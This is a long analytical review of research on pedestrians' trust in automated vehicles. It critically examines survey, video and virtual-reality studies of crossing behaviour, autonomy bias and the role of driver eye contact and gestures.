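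*Wait or cross?* describes its method as virtual reality, but its 603 participants took an online survey in which they watched a video of a virtual scene and pressed a button. Its results therefore have the strengths and weaknesses of a video study.

### Thirty people and three driving styles

Jayaraman and colleagues measured both trust scores and behaviour. Their 30 participants, 28 of them students, had a mean age of 22.5. Each wore a headset and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They had to carry three numbered balls, one at a time, across a two-lane, one-way street, which took six crossings. The researchers used this errand to hide their interest in the crossings.

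The cars had nobody inside and approached at 56 km/h (15.6 metres per second). Three gaps out of four lasted three seconds and the rest lasted five, so participants had a reason to wait and watch. The researchers programmed three driving styles:

| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car reacted | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| Speed when someone was waiting to cross | 4 m/s | 7 m/s | Full speed |
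| Distance from the pedestrian after stopping | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m |

Every car stopped for a pedestrian in its own lane, but the participants did not know that it always would. To stop within nine metres, an aggressive car at full speed would have to brake at about 13.5 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. The virtual cars could brake this hard, so participants may have learned from them that even very late braking is safe.

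Each participant encountered every driving style twice, once at a crossing with traffic lights and once at one without, in varying order. At the crossings with lights, the cars kept their green light until the participant pressed a button. After each of the six conditions, participants filled in the adapted trust scale and rated how aggressively the cars had driven.

Participants perceived the driving styles as intended, though the differences were modest. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the aggressiveness of defensive cars at 2.67 on average, normal cars at 3.44 and aggressive cars at 4.24. In the main statistical model, people who found the cars more aggressive trusted them less (coefficient −1.08), and traffic lights raised trust (0.41). Perceived aggressiveness reduced trust less where there were traffic lights (interaction 0.40). Neither a participant's general propensity to trust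 nor age, which varied little, made a significant difference.

The evidence that driving style affects trust is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used each participant's own rating of aggressiveness as the predictor, and participants gave that rating at the same moment as their trust rating. Someone who distrusts a car may well describe the same braking as more aggressive. Perceived aggressiveness correlated with trust at −0.47, but the driving style that the researchers had programmed correlated with trust at −0.08, which is not statistically significant.

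The researchers expected people who trusted the cars to take more risks, and those with higher trust did keep a shorter distance to the car and spend more time jaywalking. Crossing speed and crossing time were unrelated to trust. Unexpectedly, people with higher trust also waited longer, by about four seconds per unit of trust in the paper's table of results, although its text gives a much smaller coefficient. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the cars felt less hurried.

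The traffic lights could more simply explain both the longer waits and the shorter distances, even if trust had no effect on behaviour. The researchers averaged the trust scores for each condition before relating trust to behaviour, so their analysis mainly compares six street scenes and shows little about how trusting and distrusting people differ. Trust was higher at the crossings with lights, where people pressed a button and waited for the cars to stop. Once the lights were red, the cars stood one to three metres from the middle of the crossing, so anybody who walked past them came close to a car.

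Gaze is a similarly mixed measure of trust. While crossing, people who reported more trust looked less at approaching cars, with correlations of −0.34 for normal driving, −0.25 for aggressive driving and −0.23 (not significant) for defensive driving. While waiting, they spent more time looking straight ahead. But participants looked at defensive cars for 25% of the time and at aggressive ones for only 13%. Distrust is an unlikely explanation, since the defensive cars drove most gently. They slowed down early and probably stayed in view for longer, which would affect gaze regardless of trust.

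### Do trust scores predict crossing?

In the survey by Motamedi and colleagues, trust in level 5 vehicles correlated at 0.83 with the intention to cross in front of one. This strong correlation does not show how well trust predicts whether pedestrians actually cross.

The survey followed the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's intentions depend on their attitude, social influences and their sense of control over the action. Motamedi and colleagues found that attitude had the largest effect on intention (0.647), then perceived control (0.242) and what other pedestrians do (0.115). Trust affected intention only through its effect on attitude (0.211), which makes its effect on intention about 0.14 (0.211 × 0.647). The same calculation for perceived safety, over its two significant paths, gives about 0.44, although the trust and safety scales overlap too much for the model to separate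 them cleanly.

The way the researchers measured trust and intention may also explain the high correlation. They defined trust partly as comfort with crossing and intention partly as feelings towards crossing, so the two sets of questions overlapped heavily. Participants did not cross a road in the study, but answered both sets of questions in one sitting and on the same scale, which tends to raise correlations.

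*Wait or cross?* comes closer to measuring behaviour. Its participants, mostly young men in China, rated their trust in automated trucks, then watched a convoy of nine such trucks pass at 20 km/h. The gaps between the trucks grew from two seconds to nine, and participants pressed a button to cross. On average, they chose a gap of 5.35 seconds. Trust had no direct effect on the gap they chose (−0.02). People who trusted the trucks more perceived slightly less risk (−0.17), and people who perceived less risk chose shorter gaps (0.49). Multiplying these two coefficients gives an indirect effect of trust on gap length of −0.08.

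These coefficients are in standard deviations, and the accepted gaps had a standard deviation of 1.43 seconds. A person whose trust was one standard deviation above average would therefore take a gap about 0.12 seconds shorter. At 20 km/h, a truck covers two thirds of a metre in that time. For the one-second shift in the invented example, two people's trust would have to differ by more than eight standard deviations, and hardly any two people would differ that much.

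Even the indirect effect is open to doubt, because participants rated the risk after they had chosen a gap. Someone who had just let five trucks go by might conclude that crossing must be dangerous. The choice would then have shaped the perceived risk, which the model cannot show because it is based on the opposite assumption. Another weakness is that the gaps kept growing, so participants could be sure of a longer one if they waited, which is rarely true on a street.

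Other studies conflict with this one. *Wait or cross?* reviews three earlier studies in which people with more trust in automated vehicles were more willing to cross in front of them. In a fourth, by Núñez Velasco and colleagues, 55 people in virtual reality saw vehicles that differed in appearance. Those who recognised a vehicle as automated reported more trust but less intention to cross.

Noise is one reason for such results, because a single button press is an unreliable measure of how somebody usually crosses. With a hypothetical reliability of 0.3, even a perfect link with trust could produce a correlation of only about 0.55, the square root of 0.3. But noise cannot fully explain the truck results, because perceived risk was strongly related to the same button presses.

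Trust scores also differ from crossing decisions in that a questionnaire score sums up an opinion about a type of vehicle, while a person at the kerb judges one vehicle at a particular speed and distance. A general opinion should matter most when the vehicle gives no clue about what it will do. The trucks in the video gave a very clear clue by never slowing down, so trust that they would yield was irrelevant. Participants only had to judge whether they could get across in time, which depends more on their own walking speed than on the truck's automation.

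Habits also matter. In the truck study, people who reported breaking traffic rules more often took shorter gaps, and considerate pedestrians took longer ones, regardless of their views on automation. Surroundings can affect feelings and behaviour in opposite ways. In an experiment by Woodman and colleagues, also described in *Wait or cross?*, 28 people crossed in front of convoys of automated vehicles in virtual reality. They accepted shorter gaps on a shared surface without pavements than on an ordinary road, but felt less safe there.

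Trust can make pedestrians act faster or slower. A pedestrian who trusts a car may step out early because she expects it to stop, or stroll up to the kerb and wait because she sees nothing to worry about. One who distrusts it may hang back, or hurry across to get away from it. Researchers who infer trust from waiting time or walking speed therefore have to decide in advance which behaviour they expect. Jayaraman and colleagues did this, and found the opposite of what they expected for waiting time and no relationship between trust and walking speed.

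## Whether people trust a car less when told it drives itself

In *Autonomy bias*, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024) came closest to isolating the effect of people's beliefs about who is driving. They showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight clips of cars meeting pedestrians. Every car had a human driver, but each participant read that four of the eight drove themselves.

### Eight clips and two labels

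The clips came from film of 11 marked crossings without signals in Vancouver, shot in autumn 2018 for an earlier study. The film contained 3,176 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle passed the same point less than four seconds apart. Gill and colleagues picked out 36 with a dark, late-model saloon, because viewers could plausibly believe that such a car drove itself, and used eight of them. The gap between pedestrian and vehicle was three to four seconds in two clips, two to three seconds in three, and under two seconds in three.

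All participants watched the same eight clips. For each participant, four randomly chosen clips were labelled "self-driving vehicle" and the other four "regular vehicle", so about half the participants rated each clip under each label. Beforehand, they all read a definition of self-driving vehicles that listed yielding at crosswalks among the vehicles' tasks.

After each clip, participants rated whether the pedestrian had felt comfortable and whether the risk of injury had been low. They also rated whether the vehicle had yielded and whether it should have. Gill and colleagues subtracted the second of these yielding ratings from the first and halved the result to get a yielding score from −10 (severely inadequate) to 10 (excessive).

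Participants therefore judged how an encounter had gone for a stranger. This let the researchers show the same real encounters to more than a thousand people, but no participant had to cross in front of a vehicle.

The deception mostly worked. Before the researchers revealed it, only eight people wrote comments suggesting they had seen through it. Afterwards 102 said they had not believed the labels, but 60 of these had earlier described differences between how the "self-driving" and the "regular" cars behaved. Gill and colleagues concluded that those 60 had been fooled and did not want to admit it. They dropped the other 42 and analysed 1,091 people's answers, weighted to match the province's population on education, race and rural residence.

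### Turning ratings into seconds

For each kind of rating, the model has the form

$$r_{ij} = \beta\,t_j + c_j + p_i + a_i\,s_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the rating that person $i$ gave clip $j$. The passing time in the clip is $t_j$, and $\beta$ is the number of rating points that one extra second is worth. The term $c_j$ covers everything else about the clip, $p_i$ covers how generously the person rates in general, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. The switch $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the person saw the clip labelled as self-driving and 0 otherwise. That leaves $a_i$, the number of points that the label adds to this person's ratings or takes away. Gill and colleagues call it Autonomy Bias, and a negative value means that the person judges the same encounter more harshly when a computer is supposedly driving.

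A penalty in rating points is hard to picture, so they divided it by $\beta$ to express it as passing time. For yielding, the mean penalty was −0.35 points and a second of passing time was worth 1.40 points, so

$$\frac{-0.35}{1.40} = -0.25 \text{ seconds}$$

Viewers would think a "self-driving" car had yielded as well as a "regular" one only if it gave the pedestrian an extra quarter of a second.

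| Rating | Mean effect of the label (points) | Value of one second (points) | Equivalent passing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | −0.35 | 1.40 | −0.25 s |
| Safety | −0.20 | 1.75 | −0.11 s |
| Comfort | −0.45 | 1.12 | −0.40 s |

In a second model with a single label effect for the whole population, all three penalties were statistically significant but small. At 30 km/h, a car covers 3.3 metres in 0.40 seconds, the penalty for automation. An earlier study by the same group found that cars had to leave pedestrians 1.2 seconds more than bicycles did for equal comfort at these crossings, three times the automation penalty.

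The conversion to seconds is the weakest part of the calculation. Each clip has only one passing time, so a model with a separate effect for every clip cannot also estimate the value of a second, $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ and lowering the clip effects to compensate would give exactly the same predictions. To estimate $\beta$, the researchers or their software must fix some of the clip effects, and the result depends on which ones. The penalties in rating points do not have this problem, so it is safer to say that the label lowered comfort by about half a point on a 20-point range than that it was equivalent to losing 0.40 seconds.

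### Sceptics, neutrals and optimists

Gill and colleagues also estimated each participant's bias. Based on comfort, they classed 41% as sceptics, with a bias worth at least one second against the "self-driving" cars, and 34% as optimists, with a bias worth at least one second in the cars' favour. The other 25% were neutral. By these estimates, automated cars would have to leave 3.7 seconds more for 85% of people to be as comfortable as they are with human drivers.

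These figures are much less certain than the averages. Each person's bias is estimated by comparing four ratings with four others, and the typical standard error for comfort was 3.16 points, seven times the mean penalty. Gill and colleagues estimated that the test for an individual had a statistical power of about 3% for a bias of 0.1 seconds, so it would almost never detect one. A bias would have to reach 1.9 to 3.4 seconds, depending on the rating, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Only 13.5% of participants had a comfort bias that differed significantly from zero, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

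By a rough calculation, errors of this size could produce nearly the same split as in the article even if everybody in British Columbia had exactly the same bias of −0.40 seconds. The error of 3.16 points corresponds to about 2.8 seconds, so if the errors follow a normal curve, 42% of participants would come out as sceptics, 31% as optimists and 27% as neutral.

People do differ, because the measured biases had a standard deviation of 3.84 points, more than error alone would produce. Removing the error leaves a real spread of about 2.2 points, or 1.9 seconds. On that basis, roughly 38% of people would be sceptics, 38% neutral and 24% optimists, and the extra time needed to satisfy 85% of people would fall from 3.7 to about 2.4 seconds. Even the 2.4-second figure is an extrapolation, because no clip had a passing time of more than four seconds, and nobody knows whether the fifth or sixth second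 adds as much comfort as the second one did.

Errors in individual scores largely cancel out across 1,091 people, so this criticism does not undermine the small average penalty. Gill and colleagues used this penalty to recommend that automated cars drive more conservatively around pedestrians than human drivers do. They cite a study by Lanzaro and colleagues, which found that automated cars being tested in two American cities and Singapore left pedestrians 0.02 to 0.13 seconds less time than human drivers did.

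### Would the label stop anyone from crossing?

People who rate a stranger's crossing as slightly less comfortable might still cross in front of the same car themselves. *Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation, external appearance* (Dey, Martens and colleagues, 2019) asked people whether they would cross. Sixty participants watched videos of two cars on an empty, straight road: an ordinary BMW 3 and a Renault Twizy, a tiny electric two-seater. The researchers presented each car as either manually driven or automated, and it either kept its speed or yielded. Participants indicated whether they would cross when the car was at distances from 45 metres down to 1.5 metres.

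Whether people believed the car was driving itself had no significant effect on their decisions at any distance. Their decisions depended mainly on whether the car was yielding, under both labels and for both cars. When a car's movement did not yet make its intention clear, people responded differently to the two cars at some distances, which Dey and colleagues attributed to the cars' looks. People had less confidence in the futuristic Twizy than in the BMW, and found it easier to believe that the Twizy was automated.

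So even in the seconds before people could tell whether the car would stop, the bodywork but not the label made a difference. A street study that compares an odd-looking robotaxi with ordinary traffic may therefore record a reaction to the robotaxi's shape.

Still, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in British Columbia. Gill and colleagues point out that each participant saw only one of the two labels, so there were about thirty people per label if the groups were equal. An experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The comfort penalty that Gill and colleagues measured is about 0.15 of the standard deviation in their participants' general generosity. Detecting that between two separate groups would take nearly 700 people in each. The two results are therefore compatible, since the label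 may make people slightly less comfortable but change very few decisions to cross.

In *Comparison of VRU Perception of the Driving Behaviour*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Vollmer (2022) had people cross a virtual copy of a Munich junction in front of cars that drove identically with and without a visible driver. Trust did not differ significantly across 75 pairs of ratings (p = 0.61). Vollmer then tested whether the ratings were close enough to count as equal, which requires ruling out a meaningful difference in both directions. The test ruled it out in one direction (p = 0.012) but not the other (p = 0.101), so the study does not show that trust differed or that it was the same.

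In the interviews, participants tended to treat the car's movements as intentional when a driver was visible. When nobody was in the driver's seat, they explained the same movements by saying the sensors had recognised them too early or too late. That would fit the lower yielding scores in British Columbia, because a driver who slows late may be doing so on purpose, whereas a computer that slows late may not have noticed the pedestrian. However, the driver's presence and the driving mode changed together in Vollmer's comparison, so their effects can't be separated.

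### When the driving changes along with the label

Dommes, Merlhiot and colleagues (2021), in *Young and older adult pedestrians' behavior when crossing a street*, had thirty adults aged 21 to 39 and thirty aged 68 to 81 walk across a simulated two-way street in virtual reality. The traffic mixed easily recognisable automated cars with conventional ones, travelling at 30 or 50 km/h with gaps of one to five seconds.

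When automated cars approached in both lanes, participants set off later and took longer to cross, especially if they were younger or if the cars were close and braked suddenly. But when an automated car gave way in the near lane while a conventional car approached in the far lane, people crossed more often and in shorter gaps than in other conditions, and more of them collided with a car. This pattern was much stronger among older participants than younger ones.

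The design cannot show whether the hesitation reflects distrust of automation or the collisions reflect overtrust, because the automated cars always stopped and the conventional cars never braked for participants, so the type of car and its driving changed together. A car at 50 km/h that will reach the pedestrian in one second has to brake at about 7 metres per second squared to stop in time, so a sensible pedestrian would wait to see whether it stops, whoever is driving. The risky crossings can also be explained without automation, since people are likely to step out when a car has stopped in the near lane, and the danger came from the car beyond it. Participants may also have learned during the session that the marked cars always stop. That would be trust in a pattern of driving, which people could equally well develop towards human drivers who always stopped.

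Kamal, Farooq and colleagues (2022), in *Ordered-logit pedestrian stress model for traffic flow with automated vehicles*, measured stress during 732 crossings by 180 people on a virtual street in Toronto. They used a finger sensor to detect sweating, a sign of stress, from changes in the skin's electrical properties. They sorted each crossing into low, medium or high stress and estimated how traffic, the road and the person's characteristics affected the odds of a higher category.

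The paper concludes that stress fell progressively as the share of automated vehicles rose, perhaps because people trust automatic braking, but its figures do not support this. Compared with traffic made up entirely of human drivers, the coefficient was −0.621 for mixed traffic and −0.325 for fully automated traffic. If stress fell progressively, full automation would have the larger effect, but its estimated effect is about half that of mixed traffic. Neither coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero (the t-values are −1.17 and −0.82, and the usual threshold is about 2 in either direction). The estimate for fully automated traffic is compatible with anything from a two-thirds cut in the odds of higher stress to an increase of more than half. The model also treats repeated crossings by one person as if they came from different people, which probably makes even these estimates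 look too precise.

A deeper problem with the stress score is that the researchers scaled each person's mean stress by the lowest and highest values they recorded in the same scenario. Someone whose readings run from 1 to 3 with a mean of 2 scores 0.5, as does someone whose readings run from 10 to 30 with a mean of 20. The score shows where a person's average stress fell within their own range, but it reveals little about whether automated traffic made the whole crossing more stressful. According to Gill and colleagues, two members of the same team, Kalatian and Farooq, had found in 2021 that pedestrians were more cautious and waited longer in front of automated vehicles. The stress model gives no good reason to reject that finding.

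### Surveys that favour the automated car

The results differ when participants don't see a car. Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), in *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed people in the United Kingdom in 2016 and weighted 916 responses to match the population's gender balance. Respondents imagined heavy traffic and rated the risk of an accident from several points of view, from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

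| Point of view | Human-driven cars | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, everyone | 3.52 | 3.20 |
| Pedestrian, men | 3.34 | 2.77 |
| Pedestrian, women | 3.70 | 3.61 |
| Passenger, everyone | 2.90 | 3.18 |

As pedestrians, people thought they were safer among automated cars than among human-driven ones, but as passengers, the same people considered the automated car riskier. Most of the pedestrian difference came from men, whose ratings differed by 0.57 points, while women saw almost no difference. Hulse and colleagues suggest that respondents may have wondered whose life the car would protect first in an emergency. General distrust of the technology cannot explain why the preference reversed between the two roles.

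*Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022) also favours the automated car, though less broadly than later summaries suggest. The study used a questionnaire to compare people's intentions to cross in front of fully automated and human-driven vehicles in risky situations. Respondents were more willing to cross in front of the automated vehicles in some scenarios, and those with more trust had stronger intentions to cross. Motamedi and colleagues report that respondents generally viewed the vehicles favourably and expected them to yield more readily, and that this belief led to riskier behaviour. But the survey measured only intentions, so it did not show that people behaved more riskily.

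### Why the answers differ

The two opposing effects are both small. In the British survey, respondents answering as pedestrians favored automated cars by about 0.2 standard deviations, while in British Columbia people were less comfortable with automated cars by about 0.15 standard deviations.

| Study | What distinguished the automated car | What people did | Result for the automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
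| Gill and colleagues | The label | Rated clips of someone else crossing | Slightly less comfortable |
| Dey and colleagues | The label | Watched videos and said whether they would cross | No significant difference |
| Vollmer | No visible driver | Crossed in virtual reality and rated trust | No significant difference |
| Dommes and colleagues | A recognisable car that always stopped | Walked across a simulated street | More hesitation, but also riskier crossings |
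| Kamal and colleagues | The share of automated cars in traffic | Crossed with a stress sensor | No significant difference |
| Hulse and colleagues | The wording of the question | Rated the risk of an accident | Less risky for pedestrians |
| The 2022 questionnaire | The wording of the question | Stated an intention to cross | Higher intention in some scenarios |

Both clearly favourable results come from people who answered a general question. A question about walking among human-driven cars probably makes people think of all kinds of drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. People who watch one clip see a single driver who does nothing dramatic, so the computer has less to improve on.

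The best evidence that the type of question matters comes from the British Columbia sample, where country and year were the same for everyone. Men were more enthusiastic than women about the development of self-driving vehicles, yet the self-driving label lowered their ratings of the clips more than it lowered women's, after controlling for factors such as familiarity with the technology. The correlation between a person's enthusiasm and their bias was only 0.1, and correcting for noise in the individual bias scores would raise it only to just under 0.2. Asking a general question does not by itself produce a favourable answer, however, since anxious participants in British Columbia slightly outnumbered enthusiastic ones.

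The studies also asked people to rate different things. Hulse and colleagues asked about accidents. In British Columbia, the penalty was smallest when people were asked about injury risk (0.11 seconds) and largest when they were asked about comfort (0.40 seconds). People can expect a car to stop and still feel uneasy, so the choice of question may explain part of the disagreement.

A more convincing explanation, which also accounts for more of the results, is that a label leads people to expect a certain kind of driving. Surveys do not test those expectations. If respondents suppose that automated cars always give way, they will prefer to cross in front of one rather than an average car, and the surveys then measure trust in the better driving they have imagined. Gill and colleagues removed that advantage by pairing both labels with the same driving. They may even have turned it into a disadvantage,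 because their participants had just read that self-driving vehicles yield at crosswalks and then watched cars pass within two seconds of a pedestrian. Gill and colleagues suggest something similar for men, who may have trusted the technology more and so judged its lapses more harshly.

The virtual street that Dommes and colleagues built also supports this account. The automated cars there always stopped, and people took shorter gaps when one had given way. If expectations are the cause, repeating the Vancouver experiment with clips in which the car slows early and stops well short should shrink or reverse the drop in trust. If people simply dislike the idea of a computer in charge, the drop should stay about the same however well the car drives. Nobody has reported that comparison.

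Country could also matter, because pedestrians' habits differ widely. *Interactions and Behaviors of Pedestrians with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a literature review, cites a survey in which 25% of Estonian pedestrians and 44% of Greek ones said they ignored red lights at least occasionally. People used to drivers who rarely yield might welcome automated cars more than people in Vancouver do. Gill and colleagues think British Columbians are somewhat more sceptical than the Americans in earlier research, but the American studies used different questions. Without the same experiment in two countries, the effect of country remains a guess. Country cannot explain why the same British respondents preferred automated cars when they were pedestrians and human drivers when they were passengers.

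The survey year is an equally weak explanation on its own. Hulse and colleagues collected their answers in 2016, and Gill and colleagues ran their survey in late 2021. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, which could have made opinion less favourable. But then the questionnaire published in 2022 should also have had unfavourable results, and it did not.

Experience may matter more than the date. Gill and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with the technology tended to judge the labelled cars more favourably, although the direct effect was not statistically significant. Familiarity also influenced crossing decisions in the simulation in *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker, 2020), according to the same literature review. Few people in British Columbia can have encountered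 a driverless car on foot in 2021, so for most of them familiarity meant having read or heard about the technology. A pedestrian in San Diego in 2026 who is told that a car drives itself can draw on whether such cars have stopped for her before.

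## What a visible driver tells a pedestrian

Gill and colleagues varied only what people believed about who was driving. An empty driver's seat also takes away something pedestrians might see, such as a face, a nod or a wave. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, write that replacing human drivers creates "a social interaction void". *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) connects this to trust, arguing that without a driver pedestrians lose social cues and that poor communication makes trust harder to build. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

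1. Drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first by looks and gestures.
2. Pedestrians can see the driver when they decide whether to cross.
3. An empty seat removes these looks and gestures.
4. Nothing else gives pedestrians the same information.

Therefore pedestrians will feel less safe in front of a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true of the same encounter. If gestures matter only in car parks and pedestrians can see drivers only at red lights, pedestrians lose nothing in either place when the driver's seat is empty.

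### How often road users look and gesture

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, watched people cross at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. One observer followed the pedestrian and another the driver. They recorded 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a driver reached the same stretch of road at about the same time. Two drivers flashed their lights, and none sounded the horn. About 4% of the drivers whose hands the observers could record made a gesture, as did about 6% of pedestrians. But the speed limit was 50 km/h and drivers had priority at five of the six sites, so many drivers had little to negotiate.

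Gestures are more common where cars are slow. Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, observed 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers in a station car park in Leeds, where cars generally drove below 25 km/h. Seventeen percent of pedestrians and 12% of drivers made hand gestures, mostly to say thank you or to show who had right of way. Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, found that drivers gestured to sort out right of way and pedestrians to express thanks, and that gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Because a pedestrian's thank-you does not settle who goes first, these counts overstate how often people use gestures to negotiate.

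Looks are far more frequent. In the car park, 42 of the 52 drivers whose heads the observers could see turned towards the pedestrian, and pedestrians looked towards the driver in 65% of encounters. Pedestrians had priority in 29 of the 43 encounters in which they looked and in 14 of the 23 in which they did not, which is not a significant difference. But drivers slowed without stopping more often when the pedestrian did not look (15 of 23 encounters) than when the pedestrian did (12 of 43). They may have wanted to be able to either stop or continue, because they could not tell whether the pedestrian had noticed them.

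Eye contact, in which each person sees the other looking, is much harder to count than looks towards a vehicle. Lee and colleagues dropped their category for clear eye contact after a pilot study because observers could not be sure when it had happened. Although 89% of pedestrians looked towards an approaching vehicle, they may have been judging its speed. When the researchers questioned 144 people who had just crossed, only 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

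Eye contact had a much larger role in another study, at a zebra crossing. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* cites this research, in which 84% of people said they tried to make eye contact with drivers. That figure doesn't show how many succeeded. In the British government's research on shared spaces, streets where pedestrians and vehicles mix without the usual kerbs and crossings, observers saw nobody negotiate by eye contact, according to TransportXtra's *Eye contact rarely used to negotiate in shared space*.

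Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* describes a study by Pipkorn and colleagues that used American data from ordinary driving and found that drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of encounters. The study included movement and gaze as well as waving, so this figure doesn't contradict the European finding that 4% of drivers gestured. It shows that drivers and pedestrians often respond to each other, which they can do by slowing down or hesitating.

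Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, estimated which features of an encounter best explained people's behavior. Pausing, changes in acceleration and time gaps were important at marked crossings, while distance and two-way gaze were important away from them. Exchanging looks therefore seems to help most where no road marking shows who goes first.

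### Whether pedestrians can see the driver

AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, tested whether people can see through a windscreen. They photographed a Lincoln saloon from adult eye height at six distances, from 5 to 30 metres, in nine lighting conditions, including sunshine, sunset, shade, glare and night. Some photographs showed the driver looking straight ahead, some showed the driver looking at the camera, and some showed an empty driver's seat.

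The researchers asked 180 people online whether they could see if there was a driver, and asked another 180 where the driver's eyes were looking. Each person saw 12 photographs, all in the same lighting, and could answer "I can't see".

| | Is there a driver? | Where is the driver looking? |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "I can't see" | 71% | 87% |
| Correct, among definite answers | 80% | 60% |
| Correct, among all answers | about 23% | about 7% |

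The last row follows from the other two. Someone guessing between two gaze directions would be right half the time, so even people who thought they could see the driver's eyes did little better than chance.

Participants said they could not see whether there was a driver in about 60% of answers at 10 metres and 90% at 25 metres. The driver's gaze was harder to see, with 60% unable to see it at 5 metres and 91% at 15. The share of participants who believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen and make eye contact fell from 79% before the task to 53% afterwards.

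The pedestrian watching the 30 km/h car from the kerb is most in doubt while it is between 40 and 16 metres away. The photographs suggest that over most of that distance she usually can't tell whether anyone is in the driver's seat. By the time she can, the car is probably either already braking or not going to stop.

Still photographs on a computer screen probably understate what people see on a street, where a driver's turning head or raised hand is easier to notice than their pupils. The average also gives night and glare as much weight as ordinary shade.

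A larger problem is that AlAdawy and colleagues' conclusion about crossing applies only to people who cross in a gap, ahead of a car that may not slow down. They calculate that at 25 mph (40 km/h), more than 99% of pedestrians would start to cross before they could see the driver or the driver's gaze. But in the zebra-crossing research cited in the focus-group study, 46% of pedestrians waited until the vehicle had stopped, 18% waited until it slowed, and 2% crossed without waiting for a reaction. In the remaining 34% of cases, the vehicle did not give way. Excluding those cases, about 70% of pedestrians started crossing in front of a stationary car, which is often close enough for the driver to be visible.

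### What disappears with the driver

Nobody can wave from an empty driver's seat, so the third premise is true. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022) measured second by second how much such signals matter to pedestrians. They showed 1,835 people animated videos of a small car approaching at 13 km/h. In most of the videos, the car braked, stood still for about five seconds and drove off. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. Every video included a driver, who turned his head towards the viewer at different moments or not at all.

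When the driver started looking at participants as the car began to brake, 50% of them felt safe by the time it stopped, compared with 31% when he kept looking straight ahead. Before the car braked, his gaze made no significant difference. When the car drove off again, participants quickly let go of the key they held down to show they felt safe, whether or not he was looking at them.

The gain of 19 percentage points is close to a best case for eye contact. The researchers chose a low speed because they expected eye contact to matter more there, and they narrowed the camera's view so that the car looked larger. Nearly all participants noticed the eye contact in most of the videos that included it, although the car stopped more than 12 metres away. At that distance, most people looking at the MIT photographs could not make out a driver's gaze. The job advertisement was also titled "Eye contact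 in traffic", and participants had to say after every video whether the driver had looked at them.

Drivers can also make people feel less safe. When the driver looked at the pedestrian during the approach and then looked away as the car stopped, fewer people felt safe than when the driver never looked at them. An empty driver's seat removes discouraging signals like this one, or the sight of a driver on the phone, along with the encouraging ones. The argument that pedestrians lose reassurance without a driver assumes that the missing signals would mostly have been reassuring, which depends on how attentive drivers are.

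A pedestrian's signals to the driver also matter. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues in which more drivers stopped when a pedestrian looked them in the eye than when the pedestrian looked above their head. Looking at the driver can have this effect even if the pedestrian sees only a reflection in the windscreen. If the driver's seat is empty, the pedestrian has no driver to influence this way and may not know whether the car's sensors detect where she is looking.

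### When motion leaves doubt

In many ordinary encounters, a car's distance and early braking tell a pedestrian enough to decide whether to cross, without any cue from the driver. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, a literature review, cites work in which pedestrians felt equally safe with automated and manually driven vehicles when they had only the vehicle's movement to go by.

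A pedestrian cannot tell from braking alone why a car is slowing. At the Leeds junction that Lee and colleagues observed, 30% of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian under observation, but 58% slowed for other vehicles. Only 7% stopped for the pedestrian, while 27% stopped for traffic. A pedestrian who took every slowing or stopped car as an invitation to cross would often have been wrong. A glance or wave from the driver can show whom the car is stopping for.

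It is also hard to tell whether a slow car will yield. The driver of the 30 km/h car has to start braking well before the crossing in order to yield, but at 10 km/h the same fairly firm braking takes only 1.3 metres, so the driver can wait to decide until the car has almost reached the pedestrian. Slowing down is not a clear sign of yielding either, because a driver creeping through a car park may slow after spotting a space.

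A stopped car's motion does not show whether it is about to pull away. Suppose a car in the far lane has stopped 4 metres from the crossing, and it pulls away at a gentle 1 metre per second squared just as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. It reaches her path after 2.8 seconds, while she is still in its lane, which she enters after 2.2 seconds and leaves after 4.4. She can see the car start, but has to notice and react before it reaches her. Knowing beforehand that the driver is waiting for her would help her a great deal.

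Gestures are most common and drivers are easiest to see when cars are slow and close and it is unclear who has priority. The argument that pedestrians lose useful information when the driver is removed is therefore much stronger for car parks and for cars that have already stopped than for a 50 km/h road, where they lose very little.

### Reassurance without a signal

A defender of the argument can reply that a driver may reassure pedestrians without sending any signal, simply because a human in the car is responsible for what it does and can be blamed. The driver could also be hurt in a crash, but a car protects its driver well in a collision with a pedestrian, so guilt and punishment are probably stronger deterrents. On this view, it does not matter that pedestrians rarely see the driver, because they assume an ordinary car has one and lose that reassurance only when they learn that a car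 does not.

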